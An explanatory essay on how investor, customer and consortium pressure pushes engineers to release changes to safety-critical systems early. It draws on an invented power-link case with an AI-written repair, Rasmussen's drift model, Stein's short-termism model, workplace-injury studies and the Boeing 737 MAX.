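# Commercial and consortium pressure on engineering caution in safety-critical systems

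## The decision to hold or release, and who presses on it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or stop a service that lives depend on. Aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems are standard examples, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists power-grid control alongside them. The engineers who maintain such a system regularly decide whether a change is ready to go into service, and investors, customers, partners or owners with money at stake often want the answer sooner than the engineers can give it. Safety researchers call this production pressure, meaning any demand for output, schedule or revenue that competes with safety work. The problem is much older than artificial intelligence, but AI has made it more acute because an AI system can now write a repair in minutes while testing it still takes days.

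### An invented case: the power link

In an invented case, several companies jointly own a high-voltage link between two electricity grids and pay a specialist firm to run it. One evening a fault in the control software shuts the link down. An AI tool analyses the fault logs and proposes a repair in twenty minutes. The firm's engineers read the repair and see nothing wrong with it, but ask for ten days to test it. The owners lose revenue every hour the link is down. They want it running by morning, and they tell the firm that if it won't restart the link, they will appoint another firm that will.

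The firm is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its safety. The owners form a *consortium*, several companies or public bodies that jointly own or fund a system which one operator runs for them. To *hold* a change is to keep it out of service until engineers have verified it, and to *release* it is to put it into service. An *override* is an order to release a change against the advice of the engineers responsible for safety, given by anyone with the authority to do so, whether the consortium's board or the operator's own chief executive. The owners' parting remark is a *replacement threat*, a stated or understood threat to give the work, contract or job to someone else if the operator holds. The repair is an *AI-made fix*, a repair, patch, setting or control action that an AI system wrote or chose, even if an engineer types it in.

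The ten days are for *verification*, the tests, analysis and review that show a change does what its makers claim and nothing harmful. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes where verification fits in the traditional engineering of critical systems. Engineers first describe the system's surroundings and state what it must do there. They look for hazards, write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the requirements cover every hazard they found. They specify the system only after these steps, then build it and verify that it meets the requirements. The more critical the system, the more independent of its developers the verifiers have to be. The methods are mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "slow and expensive", though industry knows how to do them.

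They also write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The failures came from requirements that missed a hazard, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor. The same could happen with the power link. A fix can pass every test its engineers wrote and still be dangerous if nobody thought of the grid condition in which it malfunctions. The engineers therefore spend some of the ten days working out what to test.

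Holding also carries risks, since an idle link may leave both grids with less in reserve. The National Academies treat safety as a matter of degree. In their account, risk combines the frequency and severity of harm, and a system is safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. On the night of the fault, the operator cannot yet say whether the repaired link's risk would be below that level.

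### Why work drifts towards the edge

The invented case could end badly without anyone being reckless. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of how reasonable people can together cause an accident. Jens Rasmussen was a Danish researcher whose group at Risø National Laboratory began with control systems for hazardous plants. The group found that it had to study operators, then managers, then regulators and lawmakers to explain accidents.

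His model begins with the freedom that every job leaves to the people doing it. No procedure settles every detail, and Rasmussen held that in practice people never follow rules to the letter (civil servants who want to strike do so by "working to rule"). Three boundaries enclose the space in which people make these choices:

- Past the boundary of economic failure, the organisation cannot pay its way.
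- Past the boundary of unacceptable workload, its staff cannot keep up.
- Past the boundary of acceptable performance, which can be called the safety boundary, it may lose control of the hazard.

Work within this space shifts from day to day as conditions change and people try small adjustments. Rasmussen compared these shifts to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. Alone, they would have no particular direction. But management pushes steadily away from economic failure, creating what he called a cost gradient, and staff find easier ways of working, creating an effort gradient. Both gradients lead away from boundaries that people can feel and towards the safety boundary. Rasmussen concluded that the result will "very likely" be a systematic migration towards that boundary, and that an accident may follow if crossing it is irreversible.

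In the power-link case, the owners are an obvious source of the cost gradient. The effort gradient is less obvious. Ten days of tests means long shifts for engineers who already have a plausible fix, and some of them would probably be glad of a reason to stop. The pressure also need not start with the owners. Rasmussen depicted risk management as a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, company and management down to staff and the physical process, with market conditions and financial pressure acting on it from outside. He recalled a marine safety official who warned, after a ferry accident, that banks and investors were increasingly running ships in place of shipping professionals. A consortium also has lenders and customers, whose demands may reach the control room as no more than a question about tomorrow morning.

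The safety boundary is hard to see because hazardous systems are designed with several layers of defence, so that no single failure causes a disaster. When one layer is breached, the others hold, and the breach has "no immediate, visible effect". By contrast, accountants notice a loss within weeks, and tired staff notice overload the same night. How far one person can safely go also depends on which defences other people have already weakened, often in another department or company.

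Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the capsize to extra equipment fitted by a shipyard, overloaded lorries, excess passenger numbers, the design of the berth, time pressure from operations managers, and the crew's working patterns. Different people had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time locally, and none of them could see the state of all the defences at once. One ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour was then enough to cause the accident. He argued that without that trigger, another would probably have caused it later.

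A recent failure in office software followed the same pattern. Microsoft began installing an update on its mail-routing servers in July 2026, and it ran without trouble for more than three months. On 12 November, according to Infobae's *Outlook, los vuelos y Apple fallaron en seis días* (2026), about 14% of the servers were off for routine work when a network problem diverted extra traffic to the rest at the busiest hour of the North American day. Within about two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Microsoft had tested the update on machines older than those in service, and the defect hardly showed in those tests, so everyone involved had good reason to think the update was safe until the servers failed.

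A morning restart of the power link carries the same danger. It would probably go well, but a first day without problems would not show whether the fix was sound or had used up the last of the margin. It would also make the next early release easier to defend, a process sociologists call normalisation of deviance.

Rasmussen's model has no units, so nobody can use it to measure how far an organisation is from its safety boundary. His evidence came from court reports on the Bhopal gas leak, the Flixborough chemical-plant explosion, and the Zeebrugge and Chernobyl disasters. Companies that drifted in the same way without an accident left no court reports, so these cases don't show how often drift ends in catastrophe. They do support the narrower claim that drift under cost pressure came before several serious accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from Rasmussen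 and the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the practical lesson that, because the drift is predictable, designers can guard against it and operators can watch for early signs of it.

Rasmussen doubted both wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People adapt to a wider margin and use it up, and a campaign works only while someone keeps pushing it. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a nursing study that uses a later version of the model, warns that over-regulation leads to more violations. Rasmussen favoured finding the boundary and making it visible to the people who work near it. He thought that work close to a known boundary might be safer than work behind a wide margin that erodes unnoticed. On this view, the ten days of tests are useful because they let the engineers push the repaired controls past the boundary in a simulator, where crossing it hurts no one.

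### What AI changes

When people wrote repairs by hand, finding and correcting a fault could take days, and no owner could demand a restart before a repair existed. In the power-link case, the repair exists after twenty minutes. From then on, the engineers' request for time is the only obstacle to revenue that the owners can see, so caution looks like the cause of the outage.

Faster development also produces more changes to review. The best measurements come from commercial software, where a bad change seldom endangers anyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes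 that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review made up the difference.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues count that as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. Their figures also may not apply directly to a power link. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in newer codebases but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the control software of a long-lived installation may well resemble the older group. The decline in review seems more likely to carry over. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers at a large multinational described the same strain and linked volume and productivity pressure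 to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review.

AI can also create more occasions for hurried changes. After a run of outages in November 2026, Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, argued that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations feel intense pressure to patch immediately, sometimes with several updates at the same time (Rimjhim Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*).

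The evidence for Warner's explanation is patchy. According to Infobae, Microsoft's final report rules out AI tools as the source of the faulty change. In IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reports "zero evidence" of anything AI-related in the network failure that stopped flights across the United States on 13 November. The outage at the National Security Agency fits Warner's explanation best, because the Director of National Intelligence said the agency's network went down while it was installing a fix for flaws discovered the month before. It is unclear from the Director's remarks whether AI had found those flaws.

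### What AI leaves unchanged

Writing a fix faster does not shorten its tests. Operators of high-voltage links often test control software on a replica, a copy of the real control equipment wired to a simulator of the grid. *Unlock capacity through HVDC C&P replica as a service business model* (2026), a paper from the grid engineers' association CIGRE, lists software testing and fault investigation among the uses of such replicas. The simulator runs in real time, so a disturbance that lasts an hour on the grid takes an hour in the laboratory. Engineers can do much of the other testing purely in software, outside real time, so ten days might well shrink with better tools, though how far depends on the tests.

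The physical consequences also stay the same. A software company can undo a bad change and apologise. An operator can reinstall the old control software too, but by then the link may have disturbed two grids or damaged equipment that takes months to replace.

In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, state: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for it, and that operators should put AI recommendations through their existing change procedures. The guidance is not legally binding.

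The law on power links is firmer, and it complicates the owners' threat. *Responsibility of the HVDC system owner and DC-connected power park module owner* (2016), an article of a European grid code that Britain has kept, requires the owner of a high-voltage direct-current link to ensure that the link meets the code's technical requirements throughout the facility's lifetime. The owner must notify the grid operator before starting any planned modification of the link's technical capabilities that might affect compliance, and the grid operator can ask for new compliance tests after a failure or a modification. The code itself, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1447* (2016), largely exempts links that already existed when it came in, unless their owners have substantially modified them. Where the code applies, a consortium that dismisses its operator is still legally responsible for the link's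 compliance.

### Why the best evidence often predates AI

Several of the best-documented cases of commercial pressure on engineers do not involve AI. They are useful because courts and commissions questioned the people involved, obtained the internal documents and published what they found. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise draws lessons for AI developers from the research literature on earlier disasters. None of the older cases involved a repair that was finished in twenty minutes, so the effect of that speed on the people deciding has to be inferred. The newer incidents do not yet provide direct evidence. When Infobae reviewed the November 2026 outages, the FAA had not established whether the new router or its installation was at fault, and Apple had not disclosed which update brought down its services.

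## Tracing pressure from investors and the stock market

Suppose the firm that runs the power link is a listed company, with shareholders separate from the consortium that owns the link. Most of these shareholders have never heard of the link and none will contact the control room, but their investment still influences the test schedule through a series of targets connecting the stock market to the engineers.

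### From the share price to the engineer's deadline

The pressure usually starts with a forecast. Analysts predict what a listed company will earn each quarter, and investors treat the average prediction as a target. Even a narrow miss can lower the share price. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the business-school professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel recall that eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

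Executives protect themselves against missing the analysts' forecast by aiming higher. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) interviewed 20 senior finance executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, and several described three targets. The analysts' forecast was the lowest, the company's own budget was higher, and a "stretch goal" that determined bonuses was higher still. Managers can therefore miss their bonuses even when the company beats the forecast.

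In the invented case, the finance director splits the budget among the firm's divisions. The head of the grid division has promised that the link will earn a certain fee before the quarter closes, so she sets a restart date that protects it. The engineering manager receives the date along with a limit on laboratory hours. Someone then messages an engineer to ask whether the tests could finish by Thursday.

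The message that sets a deadline doesn't mention the share price, and its sender may not be thinking of it. Someone who reviews the decision later will find only the deadline. To trace the pressure, they have to work back through the people involved and find out who chose the date, which figure it was meant to protect, and who had promised that figure to whom.

### Stein's model of short-term management

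Executives often own shares in their company, so it seems odd that they would cut work that protects its value. The economist Michael Jensen argued in the 1980s that executives who care about the share price have no reason to be short-sighted, because investors will see through inflated earnings. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. His model works like this:

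1. A company's earnings have a lasting part and a passing part, and nobody can observe the two separately. Investors use this year's earnings as a clue to all future earnings.
2. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by dropping work that would have paid off later. They drop the least valuable work first, so each extra pound costs more than the one before.
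3. Outsiders cannot see how much managers borrow.
4. Managers care about long-run earnings, but also about today's share price, because they will sell some of their shares at that price.
5. Investors expect a certain amount of borrowing and allow for it when they value the company. Each manager takes that allowance as given and borrows until the last pound is no longer worth its cost.

The model can start in any period, and a year is used here for simplicity. The result is an equation for the cost of the last pound borrowed:

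c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here c′(b) is what that last pound costs in next year's earnings, r is the yearly return that shareholders require, and π is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at today's price. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much investors rely on current earnings when they predict future ones. If π is zero, c′(b) is 1 + r, and managers borrow nothing.

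As an invented example, let r be 10%, π be a tenth and α be a half. An extra pound of earnings this year leads investors to expect an extra 50p every year from now on, which raises the company's value by £5. Managers who will sell a tenth of their shares count that as another 50p, on top of the pound itself. The equation implies that they would sacrifice up to about £1.83 of next year's earnings to report one more pound now, although they plan to keep nine tenths of their shares.

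Stein notes that, besides share sales, π can represent the chance of a takeover or the company's need to raise money by issuing new shares. A company with plenty of cash has a lower π and can more easily withstand looking unprofitable for a while.

Testing fits Stein's model well because outsiders can't see how thorough it was. Stein observes that managers are least likely to sacrifice spending that shows up clearly in the accounts, such as new plant and equipment. A listed operator might therefore keep building a converter hall while it trims laboratory hours. In the model, though, the cost of borrowing is certain and arrives in the next period. Skipping tests creates a risk of failure, perhaps years away, when the responsible executive may have left. That difference probably strengthens the temptation to cut testing, though Stein did not model it.

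The behaviour persists even though it doesn't mislead investors. Suppose they know that operators of this kind usually skip £2 million of testing a quarter, and value them accordingly. One quarter, a careful manager pays for every test and reports £2 million less profit than usual. Investors cannot see the tests, so they take the shortfall as a sign of a weaker business, and the share price falls. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting. Everyone would be better off if managers ran every test and investors expected them to, but each manager could then gain by skipping a few.

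An operator could therefore weaken the trap by making its testing visible, for instance by having an independent laboratory publish how much of the planned testing was completed. Investors could then tell whether a weak quarter reflected careful testing or poor performance.

### What finance executives admit

Stein warned that his theory would be hard to test directly, because conventional accounts do not show the sacrifices it describes. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal therefore asked executives what they would do. Besides their interviews, they collected survey answers from 401 companies, mostly in November 2003. About one in ten of the executives they approached replied, and the main results cover 312 listed companies.

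One question described a quarter that was nearly over, with earnings likely to fall short of the target. The executives said which legal responses their company might choose:

| Response | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

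Most of these executives would rather change the company's operations than its accounting. Graham and colleagues suggest that the then-recent accounting fraud at Enron had made even lawful adjustments look suspicious. If so, stricter accounting may have moved some of the pressure from the finance department to operations.

More than 80% of the executives said that meeting targets helped maintain or raise the share price, and over three quarters cited managers' reputation with outsiders, but only 40% cited bonuses. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." The researchers add that executives may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about their own pay.

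The survey also covered 46 private companies. About 86% of them would cut discretionary spending, slightly more than among listed companies, though the difference could be chance. The private companies worried more about lenders. About 70% said that meeting targets helped them avoid breaking the conditions of their loans, compared with 27% of listed companies. Anyone tracing pressure at a private operator should therefore read its loan agreements before concluding that investors played no part.

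The executives were answering about a hypothetical quarter, and what they do may differ from what they say. The question also grouped maintenance with advertising, and only about 3% of the companies were public utilities. The survey therefore does not show that four in five operators would cut safety tests, but it is good evidence that many executives regard cutting useful work as a normal way to reach a target.

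### Injuries when companies just reach the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for physical harm to workers in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They reasoned that companies that exactly meet or barely beat their earnings forecasts have more often strained to do so than companies that miss them or beat them comfortably. They matched earnings to injury records that OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, collected from individual shops and factories between 2002 and 2011. The sample held 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies, according to their article reposted on Metroforensics (2017).

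According to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just reached the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at other companies. The difference is roughly five workers per thousand. After the researchers controlled for other differences, the injury rate was still 5% to 15% higher in the first group.

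Companies that just reached the forecast had more injuries when they had cut discretionary spending by an unusual amount, and also when employees were producing more. Caskey and Ozel think these companies spent less on training and supervision, and that staff worked faster or longer. Both changes could also affect the power link, by reducing laboratory hours and lengthening shifts.

The pattern was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Managers in each of these settings have a more immediate reason to notice injuries, which supports the view that the extra injuries came partly from inattention under pressure.

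The study has limits for anyone responsible for a hazardous system. It excluded companies in regulated industries, which probably rules out most grid operators. Employee injuries are much more common than failures of a whole system, and a company can be good at preventing falls while neglecting its control software. Because companies did not reach their forecasts at random, something else, such as a rush of orders, may have raised both earnings and injuries.

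Research also links shortages of money to worse safety. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debts and when its cash flow fell, and dropped when it received extra cash. Managers in these cases may have wanted to spend more on safety but lacked the money, whereas Stein's managers choose to spend less than they could. A reviewer should find out which applied, because a loan can fix a shortage of money but probably won't change a decision to spend less.

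### The case that markets reward care

Shareholders also lose money when an operator causes an accident, so they have reason to want careful managers. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Even shareholders who plan to sell next week may benefit from care. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if the share price rises as soon as investors learn of a worthwhile long-term investment, traders don't need to wait for it to pay off. This argument depends on investors learning of the investment, whereas Stein's model concerns spending they can't see.

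Analysts might help investors see more of a company's work on safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies also invested more in safety, and their managers were more likely to discuss it on calls with investors. In the published version, the link was stronger where companies had weak internal governance or few union members, as one would expect if analysts were making up for a lack of other supervision.

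This result is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's. Analysts may discourage careless management in general but still increase the danger for a few weeks whenever a company is close to missing their forecast. Having fewer analysts isn't a simple fix, because the company would also lose their scrutiny.

Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw, in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), found that injury rates fell after private-equity buyouts of listed American companies. In these buyouts, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and takes it off the stock exchange. The fall is surprising given the findings on debt, and it suggests that demanding investors don't always make work more dangerous. The new owners may have managed better, or leaving the stock exchange may have freed managers from quarterly forecasts, as Stein would predict.

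The studies suggest that pressure does the most harm when a company is close to a target and short of money, and outsiders can't see what its managers are cutting. They give much less support to the general claim that shareholders oppose safety.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's postponed listing

AI companies offer a recent but loose test of both views, because training a new model differs from releasing a repair into a power grid. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress. The shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45,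 according to the Associated Press report that WPXI carried.

The day's rise in the share price may not show that investors reward caution, because about half of it came after the first reaction to the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares were up only about 7% when the market opened, with the announcement already public. Later they were up 8% at $99, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. The later gains may have come because investors needed time to digest an essay of more than 4,000 words, or because of other news.

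Investors might have bought shares because of other news, rather than to reward caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown, but an investor might have taken them as a sign of a technical lead. Amodei's essay also proposed mandatory testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build the next one. An investor might have thought such rules could slow Anthropic's rivals.

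Economists normally handle this problem by using months of prices to estimate how much a share moves on an ordinary day, and subtracting the movement of the wider market. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, which was too short to establish what an ordinary day looked like. Even with a long price history, a single announcement would be weak evidence.

Stein's paper gives another reason for doubt. Earlier research had found that share prices usually rise when companies announce more investment, and Jensen concluded that managers were not cutting investment to please shareholders. Stein replied that managers under pressure approve only exceptionally good projects, so every announcement is exceptionally good news. Similarly, a chief executive who fears investors may announce only the delays he expects them to accept, in which case the price reaction would be no evidence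 about the delays he decided against. A public delay is also easy to see, unlike the tests that Stein's managers would skip.

The price rise counts against the claim that investors always punish delay, and an executive who says "the market would never accept six weeks" would have to explain it.

OpenAI postponed its listing instead. It had filed confidentially in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes a September interview that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to *Fortune*. Altman said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public". He added that the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He also told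 his interviewer that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*).

Safety may not have been the only reason. Ma recalls that in June OpenAI was already leaning towards a later listing, and that a leading consideration then was the flotation of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then tumbled. Markets were also unsettled. A chief executive who wants to wait for better prices has good reason to mention safety as well, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

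Staying private does not remove the pressure. In Stein's model, a company that expects to sell shares soon already has a reason to look good, so the months before a listing may be risky. These two companies also do not show that ownership determines how cautious a company is. OpenAI was still private when it halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

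Stein also thought that young companies would feel less pressure over earnings, because their current profits reveal little about their future. That may apply to AI developers whose value depends on products they have not built yet. Their investors are likely to watch other signs of progress, such as launch dates and how new models rank against competitors' models, and managers can rush work to improve those too.

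### Signs to look for

Anyone deciding whether to hold a change, or reviewing that decision later, can look for signs of financial pressure in ordinary company records. Each sign in the table also has an innocent explanation worth ruling out first.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager's bonus or share award depends on a release date | Bonus rules, employment contracts, dates when executives may sell shares | The same rules may withhold the award if tests are incomplete |
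| The company announced a launch or restart date before engineers had estimated the testing | Investor presentations, press releases, the first dated test plan | Engineers may have supplied the date informally |
| Test hours or budgets fall shortly before a reporting date and recover afterwards | Planned and actual test hours for each month over two or three years | Projects may happen to finish then, or the laboratory may close for a holiday |
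| A share sale, refinancing or check on loan conditions is due soon | The finance department's calendar, loan agreements | The lender may already have agreed to more time |

A single fall in testing hours proves little, but one that recurs every quarter, whatever work is under way, would be hard to explain except by the reporting calendar. It helps to compare the hours actually spent with the hours engineers requested before anyone mentioned a deadline, because managers may have cut the planned hours too.

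At the power-link firm, an engineer could ask what happens if the restart slips into the next quarter. If the delay would affect the grid's winter reserves, the deadline has a safety purpose that the firm can weigh against the risk of an early restart. If the only consequence is that the fee arrives three weeks late, the firm can decide whether ten days of tests are worth the late payment.

### Which changes in pay have evidence behind them

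There is only indirect evidence that safety clauses in chief executives' contracts reduce injuries. Bradley and colleagues found that companies followed by many analysts had fewer injuries and were more likely to have such clauses. These companies also spent more on safety and had a better safety culture, so the clauses themselves may have contributed little. A clause that rewards a low injury count could also tempt managers to discourage reporting. For a system that rarely fails, it would make more sense to reward completed verification than a year without accidents.

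In theory, making executives keep their shares for longer reduces π in Stein's equation, and with it the gain from inflating this year's earnings. Stein also cites work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who concluded that managers need a stake in the company for several periods, until their investments show up in earnings. Both arguments are mathematical and include no data on accidents. A three-year holding period would cover only part of the risk from a hazard that may take ten years to cause harm.

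Removing bonuses tied to release dates is inexpensive and sensible, but the survey by Graham and colleagues gives a reason to expect only limited results. If executives mainly fear for their jobs and reputations, they will still push to meet the date without the bonus. A board could address that fear by agreeing in advance not to count a delay for testing as a missed target.

Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that costs imposed from outside the company may work at least as well as changes in pay. The increase in injuries was smaller where workers' compensation was expensive, where unions were strong, and where a government customer could drop a careless supplier.

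## Handling ultimatums from customers, partners and consortium owners

Customers can drop a supplier for taking more time to be careful, just as they can for carelessness. Co-owners and clients can apply pressure in other ways, so an operator who receives an ultimatum should first work out what the other side can do.

A customer who can buy elsewhere can only withhold an order. It has no authority over the supplier's engineers, so its pressure usually reaches them through their managers, who promise whatever they think will win the sale. A co-owner who controls the budget can refuse to pay for tests or staff, and may not need to threaten anyone. A client who can replace the operator can threaten to end the operator's contract. Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, had reason to fear losing its contract with NASA.

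The owners of the power link control the operator's budget and can replace the operator for imposing a ten-day hold, but doing so won't shorten the hold or restart the link by morning. A new firm would need trained staff, access to the control software and the grid operator's cooperation, which would probably take months. The operator can point this out without disputing the owners' right to choose another firm next year.

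### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of customers influencing a safety-critical design. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traced the aircraft's origins to competition with Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft, and in January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft business, told employees that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old design.

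That spring, according to a *New York Times* report that the committee cites, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. On 20 July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, including 100 re-engined 737s that Boeing had not yet formally launched. By August Albaugh was promoting the re-engined 737. An outside analyst estimated that the new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

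Airlines also wanted their existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs money and takes pilots away from paying flights. Boeing made this one of the programme's main principles. In December 2011 it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX. The contract required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training, according to a passage of the committee's report that AirInsight quotes. Southwest ordered 150 MAX aircraft that month, so the clause put at least $150 million at stake.

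The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The first version acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when sensors showed both a high angle between the wing and the airflow and high acceleration. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the same movement has less effect. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed the acceleration reading. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

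Boeing's records show how the training promise affected this work. Minutes of a June 2013 meeting record a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. In December 2015 an engineer raised the danger of relying on one sensor. Hours after Boeing's programme leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS in 2016, the company asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the flight crew's manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had expanded MCAS. Boeing later acknowledged that it had not repeated its analysis of single and multiple failures after changing the software.

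On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, with another crew flying the same plane, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated falsely four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard.

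Between the crashes, the FAA had to decide whether to let the MAX keep flying while Boeing repaired the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency did not ground the aircraft, and officials said they lacked the data to justify it.

Customers' role in this is only partly documented. The American order, Boeing's change of plan and the Southwest contract are on record, although the account of the telephone call comes from newspaper reporting. The 2013 minutes directly connect the training promise to the way Boeing presented MCAS. The connection to the single sensor is an inference, because no published document shows an airline asking for that design or a manager choosing it to save a sale.

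Boeing's engineers could have relied on a single sensor even without commercial pressure. They mistakenly assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and counter it within seconds, and that assumption made a single sensor acceptable under the certification rules. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found no breach of the agency's rules. The House committee, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. In its summary, which Plane & Pilot reproduces, the committee attributes cost cutting and efforts to protect the schedule to "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. Customers were only one source of that pressure. Boeing also spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

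In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues stress that Boeing judged each change to MCAS acceptable at the time. This warns engineers more usefully than a story about one reckless order. Boeing had promised its customers a particular outcome on pilot training before anyone knew what the finished software would do, and each later change was easier to approve if it kept that promise.

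Some customers wanted more caution than Boeing did. In 2017 Lion Air considered simulator training for its MAX pilots, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked the airline out of it, according to messages Boeing gave to congressional investigators. A supplier that says customers won't accept a delay or extra training should be able to name the customers it asked.

### How co-owners control an operator

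Oil companies have long owned hazardous systems together. In a joint operating agreement, the co-owners of an oilfield appoint one company, usually one of themselves, to run it. The others, called non-operators, sit on a committee where votes are normally weighted by ownership share.

The committee controls the operator mainly through money. Each year the operator proposes a work programme and budget. It usually needs separate approval for a large item such as a well, and must ask again if costs exceed the approved sum by more than a set margin, often about 10%. Agreements generally let the operator spend without approval in an emergency. The 1989 model form of AAPL, the American association of people who negotiate oil leases, gives explosions, fires and floods as examples. Ten days of precautionary tests would hardly count as a sudden emergency, so an operator under similar terms would need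 to budget for the tests before a fault occurs.

Some agreements make it harder than others to remove the operator. The AAPL form requires good cause, which includes gross negligence, wilful misconduct and a serious failure to meet the agreed standard of operation. Non-operators holding a majority of the shares not held by the operator must vote for removal. The operator gets 30 days to correct the fault, but only 48 hours if the complaint concerns work already under way.

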